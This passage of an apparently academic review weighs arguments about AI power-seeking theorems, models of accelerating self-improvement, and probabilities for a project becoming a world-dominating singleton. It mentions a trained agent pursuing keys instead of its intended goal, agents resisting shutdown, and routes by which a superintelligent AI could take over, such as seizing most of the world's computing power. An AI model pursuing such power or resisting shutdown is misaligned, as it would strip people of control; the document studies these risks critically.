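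Turner and colleagues warn that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Trained systems rarely follow an optimal plan, they write, and designers try to choose good reward functions, so shuffled reward functions are not a fair sample of what people would build. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Turner also found a circularity in some of the early work on the subject. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he called one of the links he had drawn between power and useful goals "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. This admission is more damaging than Langley's because it concerns a specific defect in a result rather than the general fact that premises contain conclusions.

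The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the case for thinking AI could end human control requires a wide range of agents to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Power-seeking theorems support the weaker claim that keeping options open helps with most goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank, because he has other values too. He calls this kind of gap "premise shifting". Langley's theorem has a similar gap, because people use a result about a ratio to draw a conclusion about a world order.

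Thorstad also constructs a case in which the theorem of Turner and colleagues favours a harmless outcome. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Perhaps real agents would go in, which would make it easy to keep them safe. Or perhaps they would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, including whether they would resist shutdown. The example is effective because it keeps the same theorem and changes only how the modeller divides the world into states.

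In another model that Thorstad discusses, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), an agent gives a weight to each region of a small universe and moves resources between regions. It strips a region it does not care about whenever the resources are worth more elsewhere, so humans living in a region with a low weight could lose resources. If designers gave the human region a high weight, the agent would have reason to send resources there. The result for humans therefore depends on the weights the modeller chooses, much as the result in Langley's model depends on its resource rule.

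One could reply that the theorems do not depend on perfect agents. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the approach to a range of decision-makers, including optimal ones, random ones and ones that learn from their surroundings. This helps answer the objection that trained systems are not optimal, but does less to answer the objection about designers. Thorstad quotes their speculation that training with most settings of the reward function would produce agents that seek power, and replies that this goes well beyond what they proved.

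Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the point about training with his own values. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but that doesn't make it likely that a different upbringing would have given them to him. Drawing on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, he concludes that strong claims about what agents will do need substantive assumptions about their nature and motives. Langley's model has a strong conclusion because it rests on strong assumptions about growth and resources, and it remains to be established whether those assumptions are true.

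Thorstad's argument that advanced systems would understand morality well enough to avoid disaster is weaker than his criticism of the theorems. As part of his evidence, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of how an agent with real power would act. Thorstad himself describes a simple agent that was trained to open chests with keys but instead collected keys and ignored the chests.

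Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the theorists. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. In his view, the claim predicts more for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A project close to the dominance threshold would be such an agent. It may therefore be more likely than AI agents in general to try to take control, so an estimate for the last step of the singleton argument should assume that the earlier steps have happened.

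### Multiplying the steps

People usually combine such estimates by giving each step a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened, then multiplying these probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out an argument about power-seeking AI in this form. According to Thorstad, it has six premises, which run from the feasibility of building powerful agents by 2070 to an existential catastrophe.

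The table does the same for the five steps of the singleton argument. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| AI does essentially all AI research | 80% | 80% |
| Each improvement speeds up the next | 50% | 40% |
| One project gets to this stage ahead of its rivals | 50% | 20% |
| Its lead grows until it is decisive | 40% | 8% |
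| It uses the lead to become a singleton | 50% | 4% |

Langley's theorem bears mainly on the fourth step. If it made that step certain, the total would rise from 4% to 10%, and all the remaining doubt would come from the other steps. It can't make the step certain, because the resource rule might be wrong and the lead might not be decisive.

The phrase "given the steps above" is easy to overlook. If acceleration requires automation, the overall probability of acceleration in this example is 40%, which already includes the doubt about automation. Multiplying it by the 80% probability of automation counts that doubt twice and gives 32% for the first two steps together, instead of the correct 40%. With five steps, mistakes of this kind can make a conclusion look several times less likely than a person's own beliefs imply.

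A chain can also understate a risk by leaving out other routes to the same outcome. Disjunctive analyses respond to this objection by listing several routes, any one of which would be enough. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) cites Barrett and Baum (2016) and Sotala (2018) as examples. Some of this work uses fault trees, which are diagrams that join possible causes of a failure with "and" and "or".

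Under Luuk's conditions for a fast AI takeover, meaning one that takes minutes to a couple of weeks, a superintelligent agent must exist, have the knowledge it needs, quickly turn that knowledge into control, and then misuse that control. The agent could meet the knowledge condition in two ways, by having the knowledge from the start or by learning it quickly. If there were a 30% chance that it already had the knowledge, and otherwise a 20% chance that it learned it in time, the probability for this step would be 30% plus 20% of the remaining 70%, or 44%. Counting only the second route would give 14%.

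Luuk presents the conditions as jointly sufficient, meaning that together they guarantee the outcome, but other circumstances might produce it too. Their combined probability is therefore a minimum for the probability of a takeover. For example, a takeover that lasted three months would not meet Luuk's definition of fast, but it would be just as bad for the people overpowered. Takahashi likewise describes the singleton scenario as one in which an agent overcomes all six obstacles on a list, but then gives two ways the agent could secure its advantage, either by taking control of most of the world's computing power or by continuing to upgrade its own hardware.

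The five-step chain leaves out at least one route in Langley's equations, in which the leader gathers resources for a long time and wins without acceleration. It also leaves out Bostrom's example of a breakthrough in another technology. Suppose these two routes had probabilities of 5% and 3%, which are also invented. If all three routes were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 11.5%, nearly three times the 4% from the chain alone.

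The routes are unlikely to be independent, however. If nuclear-armed states could always deter a would-be world ruler, all three would fail together. Depending on how much the routes overlap, the total probability could range from 5%, the probability of the most likely route, to 12%, the sum of all three.

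## What must happen for self-improvement to accelerate?

Once AI systems do AI research, whether progress accelerates depends on how much additional researchers help and how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

### From research labour to a growth exponent

Economists describe both effects with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the useful work it does per unit of computing power (compute). L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 52%, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts its proportional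 growth rate by 29%.

With a fixed number of human researchers, progress always slows down. This is the case where ε = −β in the growth equation dA/dt = cA^(1+ε).

Now suppose that AI can do research as well as a person. The labour available is the amount of compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so L = CA. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation and gets

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

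If compute stays fixed, δ × C^λ is constant and ε = λ − β. Growth therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, but it also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is 0.6, the growth rate rises by 7% with each doubling when β is 0.5 and falls by 7% when β is 0.7.

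Just above the threshold, the acceleration is slow. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation's solution goes to infinity after about 15 years. With the same first doubling time, but λ at 0.9 and β at 0.4, r is 2.25, and the solution goes to infinity after three years and five months.

The condition that compute stays fixed also matters, because if r is below 1 but compute grows exponentially, software efficiency can grow exponentially too, at λ/(β − λ) times the growth rate of compute. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.9, compute growing by 10% a year would sustain software growth of 20% a year. That growth would fade if the supply of new chips stopped growing.

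This derivation gives a reason for the change of sign that Langley assumed. Before automation, ε is −β, and after full automation it is λ − β. Langley's values of −0.5 and 0.3 correspond to a β of 0.5 and a λ of 0.8, so r is 1.6. If r were below 1, automation would raise ε but leave it negative, and there would be no threshold T. In this model, the reachability premise therefore reduces to the claims that AI can take over the research and that r is above 1.

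Researchers can estimate r from history. If efficiency and research labour have both grown at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this inference as part of the conventional model, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the same comparison, using the number of human researchers in a field to represent research effort. Both growth rates are hard to measure. The inference also assumes that adding AI researchers will have the same effect as adding human researchers did.

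### When the exponents change

Real exponents may not stay constant, so a more general test is useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the percentage by which dA/dt changes when A rises by 1%, which economists call an elasticity. In the model above, A affects its own growth directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and through AI labour, with an elasticity of λ. Progress accelerates if the two add up to more than 1, which again means that λ must exceed β. When a feedback loop has several links, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it, so a low elasticity at one link lowers the elasticity of the whole loop.

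The test applies only to the moment when somebody runs it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training a model than with others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the easy part is finished. Suppose two procedures each use half of the compute in a training run and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that procedure's compute to zero, the run would still need half as much compute as before. Some procedures can also improve only a little. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become only twice as fast.

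A self-improvement loop can also accelerate without making AI better at most things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI might become extremely good at optimising training code, where a program can check the results, but much worse at work that is harder to check.

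Conversely, an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of AI agents that improve themselves. If engineers repeatedly apply the same training procedure to an agent, each version may be better than the last, but the procedure does not improve. In Jones's equation, the agent's capability would rise while L stayed the same.

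### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With a constant positive ε, growth is always singular, reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this follows from using a power of A in the equation. He replaces the power with an arbitrary function, so that dA/dt = f(A). Growth is eventually faster than any exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit, but it is singular only if f(A) meets a stricter condition.

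To find it, divide the climb from the starting level A₀ into small steps. A step of size dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

Suppose A grows at a rate f(A) that stays positive. If the integral of 1/f(A) from A's starting value to infinity is finite, growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in finite time. For f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the integral is 1, so A reaches infinity after one unit of time. For f(A) = A, growth is exponential and the integral is infinite, so A never reaches infinity in finite time.

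Ord's example of a case in between is f(A) = A log A. f(A)/A is then log A, which rises without limit, but the integral is still infinite. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A itself grows doubly exponentially. Starting from about 2.7, with time in years, A would be 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three, but it would never reach infinity. The elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which falls toward 1 but always stays above it, so growth can stay above the acceleration threshold forever without becoming singular.

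Growth might follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another's work. But only a narrow range of functions behaves this way. Raising log A to the power 1.01 is enough to make growth reach infinity in a finite time, and a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find could prevent even exponential growth. Ord says he would have treated the case as a footnote if he had not also considered how long each round of improvement takes.

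### Why the length of the loop matters

AI developers improve their systems in rounds. They need time to design, train and test each successor before it can contribute to the next one. A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, so Ord instead models capability as a staircase in which each step takes one generation time.

If generation time is fixed, or cannot fall below some minimum, growth cannot be singular, however large the steps are. Only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. For example, suppose each generation lasts one unit of time and adds A² to capability A, starting from 1. Capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, so it is still finite after five units of time. In the continuous version, where dA/dt = A², it would be infinite after one.

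Ord proves that growth in the staircase model is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The improvements add up to an infinite total.

The first condition lets infinitely many generations take place before some date, and the second ensures that A exceeds every finite level over those generations. Both conditions must hold. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 1. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also get shorter with each generation, but they fail the condition because their sum grows without limit.

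Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme loops. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth generation takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop is singular, even though its improvements are far smaller.

This classification is a poor guide to real danger. Over the first hundred units of time, the loop that never becomes singular would be much more worrying than the singular one. If A starts at 1, the non-singular loop raises it to a 620-digit number after four generations, or just over two units of time. The singular loop adds only about 10 to A in the first ten units and takes about 100 units to reach infinity.

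Ord retells a more natural example of singular growth, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. As in Yudkowsky's calculation, the researchers who double computer speeds run on the computers they improve, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, infinitely many doublings take four years in total. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speeds don't need to double each time. The total time would still be finite if the nth generation of computers were n² times as fast as the first, but not if it were only n times as fast.

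Doubling time alone may not distinguish larger steps from shorter ones. A loop that doubles capability in one month has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two months. If the improvement per generation keeps growing while the generation time stays fixed, the doubling time can shrink towards zero, but capability will not become infinite in a finite time.

### How an explosion would run out

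Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but the gains from doing so would soon run out without a better underlying model. Designing better ways to train the model takes months, and replacing the machines that make the most advanced chips takes decades.

He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. At first humans do the research, and capability grows exponentially at their pace. As AI takes over, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. If each generation still improves capability by the same proportion once generation times can fall no further, growth is exponential again, but at the pace of machines. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

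Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than one month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so speed increases 32-fold in just under four years. From then on speed doubles every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 each year. If the ceiling were a million times the starting speed, the computers would reach it after another 15 months.

The ceiling might be well below perfect intelligence. Ord lists possible limits from the type of chip, the type of algorithm, the available training data and flaws in the system that started the process. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels.

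As Ord stresses, none of this makes recursive self-improvement safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and had no other effect, a decade of progress at the human pace would happen every year. The curve would have the same shape, with the same ε and no singularity, but society would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability. If only one project had the tenfold speed-up, its lead over the others would grow by nine years' worth of ordinary progress each year. Singular growth is therefore the wrong threshold for judging risk, and a project could become dangerous, or gain a large lead, without even crossing the acceleration threshold.

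### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

The tenfold speed-up is an example of progress that is fast but not self-amplifying. Burtsev (2026) models this distinction in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* by asking what happens to a small extra gain in AI research ability, such as one from a lucky discovery. The system is self-amplifying if that gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles, but not if its effect fades.

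For self-improvement to accelerate, the reproduction number R = χa/σ must be above 1. Small gains then grow, whereas they fade if R is below 1. The term comes from epidemiology, where it means the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Here a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research if nothing gets in the way, χ (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, integration and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder.

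Suppose a is 3, σ is 2, and half of the potential benefit gets through, so that R is 0.75. If the developer speeds up its reviews and experiments until 90% gets through, R rises to 1.35 and crosses the threshold, even though the AI is no more capable than before. This is why Burtsev argues that the transition need not happen at any particular level of intelligence, whereas Langley's T is a fixed point on the scale of capability.

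The reproduction number, R, generalises the returns ratio. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how much the cost of completing a set of tasks has fallen. If his measure is the logarithm of A in Jones's equation, χa equals λ and σ equals β, so R is λ/β. R also matches the behaviour of percentage leads in the growth equation, which grow only if ε is positive.

Spending more on research does not change R in the basic version of the model. If a government doubled all research effort, progress would be twice as fast, but developers would also use up the easy ideas twice as fast. A system with R just above 1 might look ordinary for years. The length of the development cycle doesn't affect whether a gain grows, but it limits how fast, because no amount of effort can multiply the gain by more than R per cycle. With R at 1.5 and six-month cycles, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a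 year. Burtsev's cycle has much the same role here as Ord's generation time.

Burtsev also simulated how rising difficulty ends the self-amplifying phase. In his simulations, the current approach to AI has a fixed limit, and progress gets harder without bound as capability approaches it. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, 50% of the way to the limit and superintelligence 80%. He varied only the strength of the feedback, *a*.

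| Strength of feedback (a) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts and nobody has measured a, but the rows are still useful to compare. With a at 0.5, R never gets near 1, yet feedback still brings superintelligence 22 years closer. With a at 3, R is above 1 only between about 11% and 30% of the way to the limit, so the self-amplifying phase ends before AGI arrives, but the gain in time is still large. The system passes both milestones in quick succession only in the last row, because R stays above 1 until the system is 87% of the way to the limit.

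The limit applies to one approach to AI, and a scientific breakthrough could raise it and bring R back above 1. A series of breakthroughs might therefore produce several bursts of self-amplifying progress, separated by slower periods.

### Feedback across the economy

Burtsev finds that a group of laboratories that learn from one another can be self-amplifying even if no single laboratory is. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues study a similar effect between sectors of the economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let developers run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research and more computers.

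An example with two sectors shows how this lowers the threshold. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.7% and the rate of hardware progress by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in hardware raises the rate of hardware progress by 0.7% and the rate of software progress by 0.4%. Either sector alone would slow down, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, each one's rate of progress rises by 1.1%, and they accelerate together. Davidson and colleagues show that, for any number of sectors, the combined strength of all the loops must be enough to overcome diminishing returns.

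*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about the same model, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the steady growth rate of output. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have historically diminished more slowly. In one simulation, with all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere automated, the economy reaches a singularity within six years. Close to the threshold, reaching a singularity could take many decades.

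The figure of 13% depends heavily on how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues use a formula in which abundant AI work on some tasks can always make up for scarce human work on others. If AI does 20% of the tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises output about fourfold, a millionfold increase raises it about sixteenfold, and output has no upper limit. Real work is often less flexible. A laboratory with unlimited programmers but only one person allowed to approve experiments could run only as many experiments as that person could approve. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter and would weaken the feedback, but they show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

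The economic loop can also operate inside one company. Cunningham and colleagues note that when better AI raises a developer's revenue, the developer can buy more chips and data. In their model, progress accelerates if three terms add up to more than 1. The first is r from the simple model above, the second represents revenue spent on compute and data for training, and the third represents revenue spent on compute for research. If r were 0.75 and the other two terms were 0.15 and 0.2, the total would be 1.1, and the company's progress would accelerate even though its software loop would fade on its own. The loop through training compute doesn't require AI to do any research. Both revenue loops are slower than the software loop, however, because construction and chip manufacturing take time.

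### More tasks, or cheaper tasks

How fast AI takes over new tasks is also central to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

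He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute. Compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

Efficiency alone isn't enough, because the tasks that only humans can do limit research output. The limit depends on σ, which in this model measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another (it is unrelated to Burtsev's σ). Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. At that value, if humans must still do half of the tasks, unlimited compute can raise research output to at most 5.9 times what the humans could produce alone. The maximum is about 370 times if humans must do 10% of the tasks, and about 134,000 times if they must do 1%.

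Capability alone isn't enough either. If a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough compute for AI to do the work of 900 more, its output can't exceed that of 1,000 researchers, however many tasks the AI can do. Giving AI more tasks spreads the same compute more thinly. Efficiency gains raise the limit by letting the same compute do the work of more researchers.

As the underlying technology A improves, efficiency rises in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks left to humans shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). Progress accelerates in a sustained way only if both of these conditions hold:

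- λη > β, for efficiency
- λμ > (1 − σ)β, for capability

With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and σ at 0.61, self-improvement would accelerate only if each doubling of A raised efficiency by more than 78% and removed more than 20% of the tasks still left to humans. The slower of the two kinds of progress determines the outcome. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is that r must be above 1, so the capability condition is an additional requirement.

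In this model, the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so AI research can accelerate without full automation. For the same reason, Tadepalli considers the model unsuitable for studying what happens after full automation. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which may be a serious bottleneck, and it counts superhuman skill at a task only as greater efficiency. It would therefore poorly represent a system with far better judgement than any human about which experiments to run.

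### Where the models place the threshold

In all of these models, the threshold is the point where feedback balances rising difficulty. The models differ in what counts as feedback and what can obstruct it.

| Model | Progress accelerates when | Compute | Full automation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's equation with AI labour, as in Ord | r is above 1 | fixed | yes |
| Burtsev | R is above 1 | affects speed, not the threshold | no |
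| Davidson and colleagues | all loops together outweigh diminishing returns | grows with output | no |
| Tadepalli | efficiency and capability both improve fast enough | fixed | no |

The same laboratory could therefore be above one threshold and below another. With r at 0.75, its progress would fade in the first model but could accelerate once it spent its revenue on chips. With r at 1.2, its progress would accelerate in the first model, but in Tadepalli's model it would slow down if AI took over the remaining human tasks too slowly. Predicting whether progress will accelerate requires evidence about bottlenecks and how fast compute can grow, as well as an estimate of r.

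The models also differ on the order of events. In the five-step argument, automation comes first, but in three of the four models, progress can accelerate while humans still do part of the research. If those models are right, the fact that AI cannot yet run a laboratory by itself is not evidence that the acceleration threshold is far away.

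## Are there reasons of principle why the threshold can or cannot be reached?

The models of self-improvement assume that AI can take over research from people and then keep improving at it. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether that is possible, using what they know about brains, evolution, physics and logic, and very little data about existing AI. Their arguments mostly concern two of the four meanings of "reachable": whether physics allows a system above the threshold, and whether somebody could build one.

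### Chalmers's argument

The fullest philosophical case for reachability comes from David Chalmers. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues from three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
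2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers keeps this definition narrow because the argument would be nearly trivial if every possible obstacle counted. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, with people or machines choosing not to continue. His conclusion is therefore about what intelligent systems will be able to do, and someone could accept it and still expect governments to stop the process.

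### Brains as an existence proof

The human brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so the laws of nature must allow such objects. Chalmers argues further that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation would be an AI. He calls this the emulation argument.

Several critics of AI deny one of these steps. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose hold that human thought goes beyond what a computer can compute. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer, so if brains depend on some exotic physical process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build machines that use it too. John Searle and Ned Block hold that a machine could behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone.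 That is enough for the argument about dominance, because a system that merely behaved as if it understood strategy could still defeat a rival. He leaves open the objection that a nonphysical mind might steer the brain in a way engineers could not copy, though he sees little evidence for such a mind.

Chalmers's other argument for equivalence is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if it fails to evolve on almost every other planet, so human existence may tell us little about how hard the task is. In his reply to 26 commentaries on the article, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers accepts that this objection and worries about evolution's complexity are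 serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. The intelligence of octopuses, which evolved separately from ours, is some evidence that the task is not extraordinarily hard, and the objection doesn't weaken this evidence in the same way.

The existence of brains shows that physics allows general intelligence at the human level. According to the emulation argument, somebody could also build it, given perhaps a few centuries. Neither point establishes whether present methods would work, who would succeed first, or whether levels above the human one can be reached.

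### Going beyond the human level

For the extension premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible because, as he points out, getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Brain emulation therefore gives little direct support to the extension premise, although it gives the best support to the equivalence premise. Chalmers fills this gap by suggesting that emulated researchers running on fast hardware could find a better method.

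Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers use machine learning to build today's leading systems, so this part of the argument is somewhat relevant to current AI development. But it supports only the conditional claim that if machine learning reaches the human level, it probably won't stop exactly there.

The amplification premise requires a much stronger assumption, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first system. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many successors follow.

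Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would hold up over dozens of generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Both objections seem right. They leave the proportionality thesis unsupported, but they don't show that it is false.

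Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't by itself put anyone above the acceleration threshold. A gain of 10% per generation is exponential growth if every generation takes equally long (ε = 0). With six-month generations, the hundredfold gain would take about 25 years. Chalmers gets a faster rise by adding that later systems would run on faster hardware and so finish each generation sooner. His argument can therefore lead to superintelligence without any acceleration, but the dominance argument would then have to rely on a large head start or on a leader's control of resources.

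Chalmers also restates the argument without the word "intelligence", for readers who doubt that it names a single thing. This version needs only an ability G, such as programming, that helps a system create systems with more of G, and another ability H that people care about and that rises with G. His examples of H include doing science, creating weapons and taking over the world. He says that whether such abilities are correlated is a substantive question. Whether programming skill brings the ability to take over the world is one case of it, and restates the gap between the acceleration threshold and the dominance threshold.

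### Speed, memory and copies

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit the upper limit of possible intelligence. An AI could also surpass humans just by thinking faster. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times as fast as a human. At that speed, it would do as much thinking in a day as a human could in more than 2,700 years.

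Artificial agents also have an advantage in memory. Research gets harder partly because each new generation of scientists has more to learn before it can contribute, and even Thorstad grants that artificial agents are very good at storing large bodies of knowledge. Software is also easy to copy. Hutter (2012) notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that once somebody has developed a digital mind, making another requires only the memory to store it and the computing power to run it. Human experts can't be copied, and each one takes decades to educate.

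These advantages are the best reason of principle to think that somebody could build a system well above human level. They depend only on having a digital system that matches people and enough hardware to run it fast or run many copies of it, without any new theory of intelligence.

Toby Walsh objects that speed is not intelligence. In the version that Everitt and colleagues report, a dog that thinks faster and faster will still never beat a decent human at chess. This is a good objection to inferring superintelligence from faster chips alone. It is weaker once a system matches human researchers, because a human mind can do much more with 2,700 years to think than with a day. Everitt and colleagues also mention Kaj Sotala's reply that an AI might have better mental representations than people do, in which case it would think differently as well as faster.

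Hutter extends the distinction by asking who would notice an explosion. He imagines a society of digital minds living in a simulated world. If their computers speed up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world appears to slow down. People outside see activity too fast to follow, which eventually looks like noise. If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants, no individual gets cleverer, and Hutter sees no clear relation between the number of minds involved in a decision and its quality. In either case, a speed explosion could happen without anyone experiencing an intelligence explosion.

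If only the minds are sped up, they can think longer about each observation, but they get fewer observations per unit of their own time. A researcher who thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human would wait 83 subjective years for the result of a one-month experiment. Speed therefore helps most in fields such as mathematics and programming, where little depends on the physical world.

Hutter's distinction does not reassure anyone worried about dominance. He contrasts an explosion that turns a fixed amount of matter into better computers with one that turns more and more matter into computers. In the second case, people outside soon compete for resources with the expanding digital society, and he thinks they could at best flee for a while. This would hold even if the society's members were merely fast and numerous.

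### Is there a maximum?

Hutter and Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They score each agent between 0 and 1 by averaging its performance over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but its score is an upper bound on intelligence by this measure. Hutter writes, "At face value, this would make an intelligence explosion impossible."

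Hutter then explains why the face value may mislead. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and extra intelligence can't improve on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line to the end of the game is far beyond any existing computer, so players can keep improving for a very long time. The question is whether the real world is more like chess or noughts and crosses, and how close humans already are to the top. Hutter doubts that they are near it but says he can't rule it out.

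A bounded score can also hide large practical differences. Suppose one system succeeds at 99% of the steps it attempts and another at 99.9%. If a plan has 1,000 steps that must all succeed, the first system would complete it about once in 23,000 attempts and the second more than once in three. Hutter similarly suggests that when agents compete near the upper bound, a tiny advantage might decide which one survives or holds power.

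The choice of scale can also make a limited improvement look unlimited. If I is a score below 1, then 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity as I approaches 1, even though the agent itself may change little. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs between mistakes, which becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. We therefore learn little about what a system could do to its rivals by proving that a measure is bounded or unbounded.

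### Ord's list of ceilings

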